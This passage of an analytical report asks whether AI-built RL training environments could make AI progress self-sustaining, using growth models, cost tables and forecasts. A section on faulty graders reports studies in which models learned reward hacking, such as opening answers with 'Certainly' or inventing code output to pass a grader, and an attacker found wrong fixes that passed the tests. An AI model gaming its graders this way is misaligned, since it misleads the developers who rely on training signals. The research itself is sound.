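People who accept the claim also disagree about what it implies. Sceptics can repeat Reed's argument that piecemeal work on environments is a sign of narrow ability, and compare this work to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. Others can reply that the companies have built a process for finding missing skills and training them, that AI is already automating parts of this process, and that each new skill might require less practice than the last. Neither side has the figures to settle this, such as the cost of giving every major occupation the attention that coding has received.

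Greenblatt gives two reasons for a lower value in his Redwood Research post. He expects what companies learn about generating data to transfer less well than other algorithmic progress to models several years later. If companies have to keep relearning how to make good environments, the returns to that work are lower than for research in general, and *k* is smaller than *s* × *r*. He also argues that when companies move more effort into environments, they take it from other work that was nearly as valuable. A rising share of effort therefore doesn't show that overall progress has sped up.

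The illustration also assumes that 1% better software makes environment-building 1% more productive. Human checking would reduce that gain. If the gain were only 0.5%, *k* would be half as large.

### Why free environments would not be enough

A task is useful only if the developer also pays for the compute to train on it. Greenblatt guesses that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that training might use 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, so the compute for one task would cost $10 to $1,000. If models made the tasks for free, the developer could spend the savings on compute to train on more tasks. The table shows the factor by which this would increase the number of tasks the same budget covers, for task prices at the low and high ends of the usual range.

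| Training compute per task | Task had cost $200 | Task had cost $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.00 | 21.00 |
| $1,000 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| $2,400 (hypothetical) | 1.08 | 1.83 |

In the last row, the developer uses more or longer rollouts than in Greenblatt's guess. Free environments then let the same budget cover at most 83% more tasks, and only 8% more if the tasks were already cheap. The gains are far larger in the first row, but a company that pays $2,000 for a task and spends $100 training on it is probably not using its money well. It could run more rollouts on each task or use the same tasks for several models. Greenblatt thinks it is reasonable for a company to spend about as much on an environment as on the compute to train with it. If the two amounts are equal, free environments double the number of tasks the company can afford.

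This saving also happens only once. A task priced at $2,000 accounts for 45% of the total cost when its training compute costs $2,400. After models cut the price to $200, it accounts for 8%, so eliminating the price entirely would save little more. The weight *s* therefore falls as the loop makes environments cheaper, and *k* falls with it. Cunningham and colleagues call this general pattern a growth spurt. AI accelerates one part of the work until the parts it hasn't improved account for nearly all of the cost, and then the acceleration stalls.

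Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. Ten extra vans don't help a delivery firm that has no extra drivers. Environments and training compute are complements, and to some extent so are environment-building and the rest of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly notes that AI research as a whole depends on compute for experiments and data for training, and that slow growth in either could hold back software progress.

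Tadepalli's model makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. In the model, AI research consists of many kinds of task that are complements. If AI can do a share α of them in unlimited quantity while people do the rest, total research output can't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people would produce without AI. Here σ (sigma) measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. If building environments is a third of the tasks and is the only part that AI can do, the limit is 2.8 times. If it is a tenth, the limit is 1.3 times.

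With *r* at 1.2 and software tripling every year, these increases would eventually put software about 14 months or three and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Growth would then return to its old rate. In the illustration above, exponential growth is permanently faster because *s* never falls, however abundant environments become. Which result is closer to the truth depends on σ, and researchers have little evidence about it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure whether labour can replace experimental compute in AI research as inconclusive.

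If practice in the environments also teaches models to do other research tasks, α grows and so the limit rises. The environment loop then becomes part of a larger loop that automates AI research in general. Tadepalli finds that neither greater efficiency nor wider automation is enough alone. Efficient AI researchers eventually have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while an AI that can do every task but runs inefficiently spreads a fixed amount of compute too thinly.

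### Better environments instead of cheaper ones

All these limits are looser if models make more effective training environments. Greenblatt expects better methods of making environments to let developers get more from their budgets for both training compute and building environments. In GRPO with groups of eight rollouts, for example, replacing tasks that a model passes 2% of the time with ones it passes half the time would yield more than six times as many usable groups from the same compute.

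Gains of this kind have a ceiling, because no more than 100% of groups can be usable. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about software that runs on chips at 50% efficiency, which can improve only by a factor of two. Removing broken tasks and closing loopholes in graders also have a ceiling, since both recover compute that training would otherwise waste. Gains from environments that teach skills no earlier environment covered have no such obvious ceiling. A strong loop would therefore depend on models finding new things worth practising. SPADE's designer improved the difficulty of its environments but did not cover more subjects.

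Building better environments also requires experiments. To find out whether one collection of environments improves models more than another, a developer has to train models on both. Experiments already take most of the compute at some companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the simple growth model overstates the case for runaway growth if better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute that experiments need.

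Forethought suggests running small experiments and extrapolating, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This may work less well for environments, because a large model may learn nothing from a collection of environments that suits a small one.

### An estimate for AI research as a whole

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to find out whether the feedback from AI to AI research is already self-sustaining. They build up a series of models, starting with Jones's. The next adds AI capabilities, which depend on software efficiency and training compute, and which in turn speed up research. Later versions add bottlenecks in labour, compute and data, and finally the revenue that pays for more of these inputs. The strength of each loop is the product of the effects along it. For the central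 loop, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of software on capabilities > 1

This has the same form as *k* = *s* × *r*. The last two terms together correspond to *s*, but they cover AI research as a whole instead of environments alone.

The calibration measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past trends, gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more software efficiency. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1. An extra point therefore also takes about 15% more research. The loop sustains itself if a model one point better makes research at least 15% more productive.

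Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. They use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them roughly four times as productive. They assume little or no benefit in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. They believe the survey answers are probably much too high, and labour is only one input to research, but even 9% is below the threshold. It implies a loop gain of a little under 0.6 for all of AI research. If environment-building accounted for a third of that effect, its loop gain would be about 0.2.

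The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year when later stages of training are included. At that rate, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the 9% estimate. The feedback also appears to be strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

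Data is among the least documented parts of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on it, and say that the relationship between RL compute and performance remains largely unpublished. Companies could publish both without revealing their methods. A better model also earns more money, which buys more environments, so capability could raise the supply even if people still built them all. In the illustration, this would appear as faster growth in outside inputs and would be hard to distinguish from the effect of models building environments themselves.

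Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back for software progress to accelerate, so an environment loop that worked well only in coding could still reach a high gain.

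## The case for a gradual ramp-up

Even a strong loop could take years to reach full strength. In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that models will help people build environments well before they can build good ones alone, that the existing trend in AI progress already includes better environments, and that the effort companies put into environments comes from other work that was nearly as useful. The first argument is the strongest. The third is weaker, partly because of his own comments on spending.

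### Models help before they can work alone

To build a sound training environment without human help, a model has to write the software, draft the tasks and find the faults in its own grader. Models acquire these abilities at different times, and people can use each one as soon as it appears. A company therefore gets part of the benefit while people still do the rest of the work.

How much it gains early depends on whether money or skilled people are in short supply. The numbers in the table are illustrative. At the start, human work and training compute each make up half the cost of a task, and the model's own work is free.

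| Share of the building work that models do | Environments per hour of human work | Tasks that a fixed budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.98 |
| All | No limit | 2.00 |

If money is the limit, models that do half the work provide a third of the possible gain, and automating the last tenth of the work adds less than a fifth of that gain. If skilled people are the limit, most of the increase comes at the end. Going from 90% to 99% of the work multiplies the number of environments produced per hour of skilled work by ten, which would look much more like a threshold. But the company would soon lack the compute to train on so many environments, so its models would not improve ten times as fast.

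Early help is also worth less if it produces only mediocre environments. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a model learned no more from 50,000 tasks with artificial bugs than from 2,400 real ones. If models learn very little from poor environments, the benefit could stay small until models can build environments of a certain quality. This is a bigger problem when models build environments alone, because people working with a model can reject the bad ones.

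By Greenblatt's estimates, AI help with engineering in general has grown gradually. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that AI tools at OpenAI and Anthropic were as useful as having engineers work 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and 1.6 times by April. On many individual tasks, the tools cut the human time to between a third and a tenth. Yet he thought they sped up overall AI progress by only 15–20%. The effect is smaller because engineers do only part of the research work, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60–80% of progress. These are an outsider's guesses and cover all engineering, not just building environments, but they show how saving a lot of time on particular tasks can have a small effect on overall progress.

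### Easy environments come before hard ones

Environments vary a great deal in difficulty, and Greenblatt guessed that the skill a model needs to build one rises with its difficulty, above some minimum. If so, automation should spread from easier environments to harder ones.

Some of the easiest work of building environments was already largely automatic in 2025. A commenter on the Redwood Research post cited MCP servers, which offer tools to AI models in a standard format. Software can collect and filter these servers, and developers can then train models to use them. The commenter thought this "doesn't unlock massive value". The first environments that models can build may therefore be among the least useful, in which case the speedup would start very gradually.

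Another commenter sorted tasks by whether they have clear limits and whether the AI company already employs people who know the field. Programming contests meet both conditions, and models mastered them early. Coding in a messy repository has no clear limits, but AI companies understand it well, so products for it followed. Models were still weak at spreadsheets and slides, and OpenAI was hiring finance professionals to help build tests for financial agents. The commenter was explaining when models learn each kind of work, but models may learn to build environments in a similar order, since graders are easier to write for well-defined tasks in a familiar field.

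Sudden changes in each kind of work can still add up to gradual change overall. A third commenter recalled that at their workplace, one update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the model reliable enough to write routine code. Earlier improvements had seemed to matter less because the model still wasn't reliable, and later ones because it already was. The commenter suspected that every codebase has a similar turning point, but with a different model. If environment-building works the same way, teams would see jumps at different times. The overall change would be sudden only if many kinds of environment depended on the same missing skill, such as spotting a grader that a model could fool.

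### Better environments are already part of the trend

Greenblatt thought better environments had driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. If so, environments have to keep improving just to maintain the pace. If they supplied a third of each year's progress, for example, their contribution would have to grow by 60% to make overall progress 20% faster, assuming other sources contributed as much as before.

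He also made a rough estimate that an advance equivalent to quadrupling training compute amounts to only about half a year of ordinary progress. Even a quarter of a year's progress "feels huge from the inside", so excitement among a company's staff is weak evidence that progress is about to outpace its trend.

Progress that comes from many separate advances is steady because the larger and smaller ones partly offset each other. Suppose a field makes 25 advances a year, and each adds one unit of progress on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. The yearly total then averages 25 units, with a standard deviation of 5 if the advances are independent. An advance five times the usual size adds only four extra units, which is less than the normal variation between years. If the field made only four advances a year, the same advance would double the progress expected that year.

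Advances also get harder to find, but companies have kept finding them by increasing their effort exponentially. Greenblatt thinks the trend needs a constant supply of promising ideas. He therefore doesn't treat each new one as a reason to expect acceleration, though a lack of them would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

The calculation above assumes that the advances are independent, but the environment loop could link them. A model that became better at building environments might improve those for coding, office work and science at the same time. The trend argument is a good reason to doubt that one better batch of environments will move progress off its trend, but it is less convincing if models take over building all the environments.

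Greenblatt counted perhaps two large breaks from the trend in about 20 years. One was deep learning at a substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet. The other, less certainly, was scaling up pre-training on text, starting with GPT-1. He thought RL and reasoning models had probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above the trend but were not a break of that size.

Two breaks in 20 years is one a decade, though he also found one every seven years or every 20 years plausible. If breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26%, or between 14% and 35% across his range. These figures cover every kind of breakthrough, so the chance of one from environments is lower. A commenter pointed out that both examples depended on hardware, because AlexNet ran on graphics chips and large-scale pre-training used thousands of them linked together.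 But AlexNet also needed ImageNet, an unusually large collection of labelled photographs, so training material contributed to at least one of the two.

### Effort moved from other work

People who expected a jump argued that companies had only recently started to take environments seriously. Greenblatt replied that any extra effort would come from other work that was almost as productive. If a company moves 10% of its research effort into environments, and that effort becomes 20% more productive, total progress rises by only 2%. If it becomes three times as productive, progress rises by 20%. Greenblatt accepted that such a large difference would push progress above the trend, but he did not think the public evidence showed a difference that large.

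One commenter compared his reasoning to the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information. The commenter doubted that it applies to companies short of people and ways to test ideas. Such a company may know that better environments would be worthwhile but still be unable to get them.

Greenblatt's view of spending supports this reply. He thinks companies could reasonably spend about as much on environments as on training compute. But in the discussion under the Redwood Research post, he expected them to spend about ten times less on environments, because they can buy more compute from an established industry while they cannot scale up environment work effectively in a short time. If he is right, companies have fewer or worse environments than they would like. Models that relieved this shortage could produce a gain that is not yet part of the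 trend.

The size of that gain depends partly on what training costs, because a company that spends more on training with a task should be willing to pay more for a good one. Mechanize, which sells environments and benefits from a high estimate, put the compute for one long software rollout at about $7.50, compared with Greenblatt's $0.10 to $1. Greenblatt attributed the difference partly to the many smaller tasks that companies use and to the profit included in published prices. He said this closed much of the gap for the hardest tasks.

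The argument is also stronger for people than for models, because an engineer who moves to building environments stops doing other work, whereas a company that runs more copies of a model adds to its total labour. Those copies do, however, use chips that could have run experiments.

AI can also seem more helpful than it is when people change what they work on. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt observed that people were shifting to tasks where AI is especially helpful, including some of lower value. An engineer who uses AI to build five times as many environments may therefore be much less than five times as productive.

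### What could arrive late or all at once

One reply to Greenblatt's post bases its forecast on how long companies take to learn a new kind of training. After OpenAI established the modern chatbot, Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up, and Google took more than two years to produce a competitive model. The commenter inferred that companies would take about two years to get good at RL with automatic grading, reaching that point in 2026 or 2027. Much of the benefit of good environments could then arrive late, and at several companies around the same time.

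The comparison gives a reasonable estimate of the delay, but it does not show that the benefit would come all at once. A company can release better models throughout the two years as it learns. It also rarely perfects one method before moving on. Greenblatt noted that companies get only one or a few attempts at training runs at the largest scale. By the time they know how to train well at that scale, they are already trying to move to a larger one.

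Genie 3, a world model that simulates how a scene responds to a user's actions, is a better example of sudden change. A commenter suggested it as a cheap source of video-game environments and thought it might trigger superexponential progress, but did not know how much compute it used. Greenblatt answered that he was mostly thinking of software engineering and added, "I don't think Genie matters." Developers would also still need to add tasks and graders to the simulated scenes. Genie could make one class of environment much cheaper without doing much to improve the coding skills that speed up AI research.

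Another commenter expected a leap in models' ability to use computers once somebody assembled enough graded tasks. The example was about 150,000 games on Steam, an online game shop, each graded by whether the model beat it. The commenter compared the likely effect to the gains when companies first applied RL properly to maths. That precedent makes a jump in one field believable. But a model that always loses a game would learn nothing from it under GRPO, so most games would need easier stages.

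Developers have also been building such collections piece by piece. Kourabi and Patel report that they reuse copied websites and feed records of earlier attempts back into training. A large set of computer tasks is therefore more likely to grow over several model generations than to appear all at once.

### Environments as part of AI research

The LessWrong reader objected that building environments is itself a central part of AI research. If that is right, it is hard to expect a great deal from automating all of AI research but very little from automating this part. Greenblatt added to the tension in a footnote to his own post, where he expected "substantial gains" from automating much of the building before models could do it mostly alone. One reader asked why this possible route to self-improvement did not have a larger place in his forecast.

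Both expectations can be right if compute and the rest of the research come to limit progress, as in the growth model. Also, if models learn to do environment work and other research work at about the same time, nobody will be able to separate out the effect of environments, however important it is.

But environments have a larger role in Greenblatt's more recent account of how companies would automate AI research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview, he described training models directly on small research tasks. A model might train a tiny language model on eight chips, or look for a bug planted in a training program. A company could also build new environments from experiments its models had run. On this account, models trained in better environments would learn to do the rest of the research, so automating environment work could matter more than its share of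 the budget suggests.

### What Greenblatt has said since

None of the posts that Greenblatt listed between January and September 2026 is mainly about building environments, so the interview is the best guide to whether he has changed his mind. He clearly thinks more highly of the models than he did. In September 2025 he wrote that they would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly alone, with people making suggestions and models carrying them out, and he guessed that this ability was about three years away. Eleven months later, he told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that models were "actually pretty good" at making environments if they had some sense of what to make.

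The two descriptions are close, though "pretty good" is a lower standard than high quality and someone still has to decide what to build. Models seem to have reached something like this stage earlier than he expected.

Greenblatt also said that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because companies knew better which ones to make and used "huge amounts of AI labor" to make them. He considered both more important than hiring more experts. In 2025 he had seen little evidence that the loop was speeding up progress, so his view of how much models contribute has changed. His account still fits a gradual ramp-up, since models could have taken on more of the work over two years without suddenly taking over. But he gave no figure for their share.

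Dwarkesh Patel gave more credit to human experts. He cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, and argued that environments had taught models to code by capturing expert judgement. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which makes up about 1.5% of economic output but which the economy could not run without. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss an input because it is cheap, but it does not show that somewhat more data would make progress much faster, or that the data has to come from people.

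Greenblatt proposed testing the disagreement by having a 2026 model build two training pipelines, one with current methods and very little expert data, and the other with 2024 methods and a lot of expert data. He expected the pipeline with current methods to do quite well, but was less sure that a model could use it to produce a model more capable than itself, which the loop requires at every generation.

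He has come to expect faster AI progress in general. In his April 2026 post on software tasks for Redwood Research, he wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be a good deal faster. In September 2025 he had calculated that, if the trend continued, it would be three years before models could complete half of self-contained, easily checked month-long tasks. By March 2026 he tentatively believed that they could already do this for software tasks that needed few new ideas.

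The two groups of tasks are not identical, but the result shows that extrapolating a steady trend can badly underestimate progress in one kind of work. He credited the faster progress mainly to models' ability to test and correct their own work. He thought their judgement was improving substantially more slowly, so deciding what is worth practising may remain a human job for longer than writing the code.

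On 27 May 2026, Greenblatt argued that fully automating AI research would probably bring a large speed-up even if progress did not keep accelerating by itself. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the size of this speed-up, assuming compute grows at a constant rate. But Greenblatt also argued that the last step to full automation would add less than a comparison with unaided people suggests, because models available several months earlier would already have made many of the easier discoveries.

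He still expects that last step to bring a large speedup. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that full automation might come around 2030 or 2031, and that his median expectation was four or five years' worth of AI progress in a single year once models match the top human researchers. In his view, then, environment-building can improve gradually, and progress can still accelerate very quickly once models can also do the rest of the research.

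## Where a critical threshold could come from

In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect a critical threshold in environment-building, though he did not rule one out. A threshold could come from a long chain of steps that all have to succeed, from faulty graders that spoil training, from the end of human approval, or from the loop gain passing 1. The chain of steps produces steep but gradual improvement. Faulty graders and the end of human approval are more plausible sources of abrupt change. The loop gain passing 1 could matter most in the long run, but it would be barely noticeable when it happened.

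### Jumps, bends and changes in kind

Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months. If better environments quadruple it in one release, and doublings then take six months again, capability has jumped by a year's progress but the growth rate is unchanged. If better environments instead shorten the doubling time to four months, capability doesn't jump, but after a year the horizon is eight times as long rather than four.

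Growth can also change from self-limiting to self-sustaining without a jump or a visible bend in the curve. When growth is self-sustaining, as it is with a loop gain above 1, it keeps accelerating even if a company stops adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the stronger case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

People who argue about a threshold often have different events in mind. Forethought describes analysts who treat full automation of AI research as the critical threshold, because they expect it to start a runaway loop. Forethought's own case for such a loop assumes only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not a jump in capability. People also use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" differently. According to Cunningham and Whitfill's note for METR, some apply it to any feedback from AI to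 AI research, while others require superexponential growth or full autonomy. If any feedback counts, AI companies crossed the threshold some time ago.

### Eight steps in a row

Building an environment takes eight steps, from choosing a skill to approving the result, if tasks and graders count as separate steps. Suppose a mistake at any step makes the environment unsound (unfit for training), and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its environments are sound. That share rises to 66% if the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and to 92% at 99%.

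A checker can remove many of the failures. Suppose it accepts every sound environment and a tenth of the unsound ones. At 80% reliability, 100 attempts produce 17 sound environments and 83 unsound ones. The checker accepts all 17 and about 8 of the 83, so a third of the accepted environments are bad.

| Reliability of each step | Sound environments | Bad share of accepted environments |
|---|---|---|
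| 60% | 2% | 85% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 5% |
| 97.5% | 82% | 2% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.8% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 95% quadruples the number of sound environments and cuts the bad share to about a seventh. The sound share rises smoothly with accuracy, though a team that had found its models' environments useless might well experience the change as a threshold. If each model generation halved the error rate per step, the sound share would take three generations to rise from 17% to 82%, and no generation would add more than 26 percentage points.

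The calculation is too pessimistic about steps whose failures are obvious. If a model detects every failure and retries the step once, 80% reliability becomes 96%, and a sequence of eight such steps produces a sound environment 72% of the time instead of 17%. But a grader that approves bad work is harder to detect than a crashed installation. If retries made five of the steps nearly perfect while three with hidden failures stayed at 80%, about half the environments would be sound, and further progress would depend on those three steps.

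Writing graders may be one of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in RL, cites an audit of coding tasks in which a language model wrote new tests to repair weak graders. About 62% of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. If repairing the grader were one of the eight steps and the other seven were perfect, only about 38% of the environments would be sound. However, the same audit describes a repair loop that ran the tests in a container, which exposed some of the hidden failures, and fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

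The checker may also fall behind the builder, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the checker accepted 30% of unsound environments by the time the builder got 95% of steps right, 13% of accepted environments would be unsound instead of 5%. That would reduce the benefit of a better builder without eliminating it.

### How much faulty grading training tolerates

The share of bad environments matters only as far as it harms training. If the bad environments are impossible to solve, the model learns nothing from them. When they make up a third of the set, the developer wastes a third of its rollouts and uses 1.5 times as much compute for each useful environment. This extra compute falls smoothly as reliability improves. A critical threshold would require training to have a sharp limit on how much bad grading it can tolerate.

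Theory predicts such a limit. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a grader that makes random mistakes. It scores the grader by taking the share of correct attempts the grader approves and subtracting the share of wrong attempts it approves. A grader that approves 80% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones scores 0.6.

If this number is positive, the model improves. More grading mistakes slow the improvement, but in principle the model ends up as accurate as it would with perfect grading. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse until nearly all its attempts are wrong. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and deliberately corrupted the scores.

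Ordinary conditions are far from this limit. The analysis covers one problem at a time, but averaging over a mixed set of environments gives a rough idea of the effect. If a third of the environments grade at random and the rest grade perfectly, the average is 0.67. In the worst case, where that third reward failure and punish success, the average is still 0.33. It reaches zero only when half the accepted environments are inverted, which would happen with the checker described above at a reliability of about 74% per step. That would be a real threshold, but few faults invert a grader completely, and learning would be very slow just above the threshold.

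In most experiments with random grading errors, training has tolerated them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the scores of whole groups of attempts while training an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. With up to 20% of the groups corrupted, the model's performance late in training stayed within one percentage point of its performance with clean grading. With 30% corrupted, it stayed within about two points. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have found a general limit.

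Gupta and Joshi describe a test that more closely resembles a contaminated set of environments, because the errors applied to whole questions. When 40% of the maths questions had inverted scores, a Qwen2.5 model still reached 72% on a benchmark, compared with 76% under clean grading. At 50%, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

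The results for Qwen models may be too favourable. These models appear in 44 of the survey's 46 training studies, and a maths version of Qwen2.5 gained 21 points on the same benchmark when trained with random rewards.

Grader mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do long decimal sums and gave the grader specific faults. With correct grading, one model reached 86% accuracy. When the grader also approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stalled at 64%. When the approved word was "python", accuracy fell below 1% because the model had learned to write Python-like code and invent the output.

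A grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer caused a plateau. One that accepted them on only one side made fewer mistakes at first but did more damage, probably because it trained the model to give answers that were too high or too low. A grader that rejected every answer in English initially rejected almost every correct answer, yet it only delayed training, and one model got past it by answering in Chinese.

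For the environment loop, the kind of fault may therefore matter more than the number of faults. Unrelated mistakes in a third of the environments might only slow training, while a loophole shared by 5% of them could ruin it. If one model builds all the environments, its blind spots are likely to recur across them, and a more capable learner is more likely to find the resulting loopholes. Even slight exposure to reward hacking can be enough to trigger it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, six models first learned from example solutions, of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed.

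Such a loophole could create a threshold that at first works against the loop. Training in self-made environments might succeed for several generations, then fail once a model is capable enough to find the loophole its predecessors missed. Removing the loophole could produce an equally sudden recovery. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct grader for one training step in ten, models that would otherwise have plateaued mostly recovered, though with a delay. Preventing a collapse required a correct grader on every second step. A modest improvement in checking could therefore produce a large gain that would look like a jump in capability.

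It is unknown whether this happens on realistic work. Gupta and Joshi found no training experiments on grading errors in long agent tasks, only audits of the graders. One audit sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and for 28.5% of them an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

### When people stop approving every environment

As long as a person has to approve each environment, reviewers' hours cap the output. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week checking environments, and each check takes an hour. They can approve at most 3,000 environments a week, however many more the models write. If the company drops the requirement, output immediately rises to the next limit. If that limit is enough training compute for 12,000 environments a week, output quadruples. Barber and Denain's interviewees already described quality control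 as the main obstacle to scaling, so the cap is probably real.

This is the most plausible source of a sudden change in the pace of progress, because it depends on a decision. Models can improve smoothly for years while the rule stays in place, and then the company can change the rule in a day. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI's capability and its use in AI research in general. They note that AI may be able to match human researchers at equal cost while companies still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

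A rule change could also push the loop gain past 1 in a single step. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) multiplies the potential gain from better AI by the fraction that survives evaluation and training to reach the next model, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. The loop amplifies itself if the result is above 1. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 times the rate at which research gets harder. If slow human review lets half of that gain through, the result is 0.75. A rule change that allowed a faster process, letting 90% through, would raise it to 1.35.

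Burtsev points out that this can happen with people still in the loop. Efficient reviewers can preserve most of the gain, while a fully automatic process can lose most of it if its output keeps failing evaluation.

The change would be most abrupt if one automated checker replaced human reviewers in every field when there was a backlog of unapproved environments and enough compute to train on them. A partial change is more likely, because software can run the tests for a coding environment but cannot determine whether a medical rubric is right. Companies would probably automate review one field at a time.

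Companies can also switch from checking every environment to checking a sample. If reviewers inspect one in ten, the same 100 people can oversee 30,000 environments a week. This has partly happened already in coding, where the Scale-SWE pipeline approved 100,000 tasks automatically and people audited 100 of them.

Checking a sample works well for estimating the rate of a common fault but poorly for finding a rare loophole. If a loophole affects 0.5% of environments, a random sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including at least one example, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. A company worried about reward hacking might therefore automate most checks but keep people reviewing the graders, or return to full human review after a failed training run. In either case, the cap would rise in stages.

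### Loop gain passing 1

If the loop gain rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, the long-run behaviour changes in kind, but the growth rate does not jump on the day the gain crosses 1.

A small calculation with fixed staff and chips shows how slowly the difference appears. Cunningham and colleagues measure total feedback as the percentage by which software improvement speeds up when software gets 1% better. A value of 1 gives exponential growth and marks the boundary, as it does for the loop gain. The table starts with a doubling time of six months both above and below that boundary.

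| | Feedback of 0.95 | Feedback of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time now | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| After two doublings, about a year | 6.4 months | 5.6 months |
| After ten doublings | 8.5 months | 4.2 months |

A difference of less than a month in the doubling time would be hard to detect after a year because measurements of AI progress are noisy, but it would be obvious after ten doublings, which would take four to six years.

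The change is even harder to see because training a successor takes time. In Burtsev's model, a gain in capability feeds back into research only after a delay. If the delay is six months and each gain leads to one 1.05 times as large in the next cycle, an extra 1% of capability grows to at most 1.1% in a year, however much research the company does.

Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In one of his scenarios, the loop amplifies itself only weakly and for a limited time, with no obvious take-off, yet AI reaches broad human-level competence after 13 years instead of 24. In another, the loop never amplifies itself, but AI still reaches that point almost three years sooner. He chose the parameters to illustrate different patterns and did not estimate them from data.

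The loop could become self-sustaining across an industry without doing so inside any one company. Suppose two developers each have a figure of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Such gains could spread through environments that vendors sell to several labs, published methods, and staff who change jobs.

Access to a company's internal data helps in estimating the loop gain, but leaves a lot of doubt. METR examined Anthropic's data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the loop explained the whole speed-up and growth had settled at its new rate, the multiplier 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) would imply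 a loop gain of 0.5 for all of AI research, with a range of 0.23 to 0.67. But growth may not have settled, and with a loop gain above 1, the growth rate would also reach twice its earlier level as it kept rising.

### The 24-hour marker

In September 2025, Greenblatt expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours in about three years, meaning they would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people that long. This was his rough marker for when models could build environments mostly alone. He had guessed, very tentatively, that human engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environment, and 24 hours is three eight-hour working days.

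The three years follow from the trend at the time. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the METR result posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on LessWrong. That is nearly six doublings short of 24 hours. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024. At that rate, reaching 24 hours would take almost exactly three years. At the 135 days he gave for 2025, it would take a little over two.

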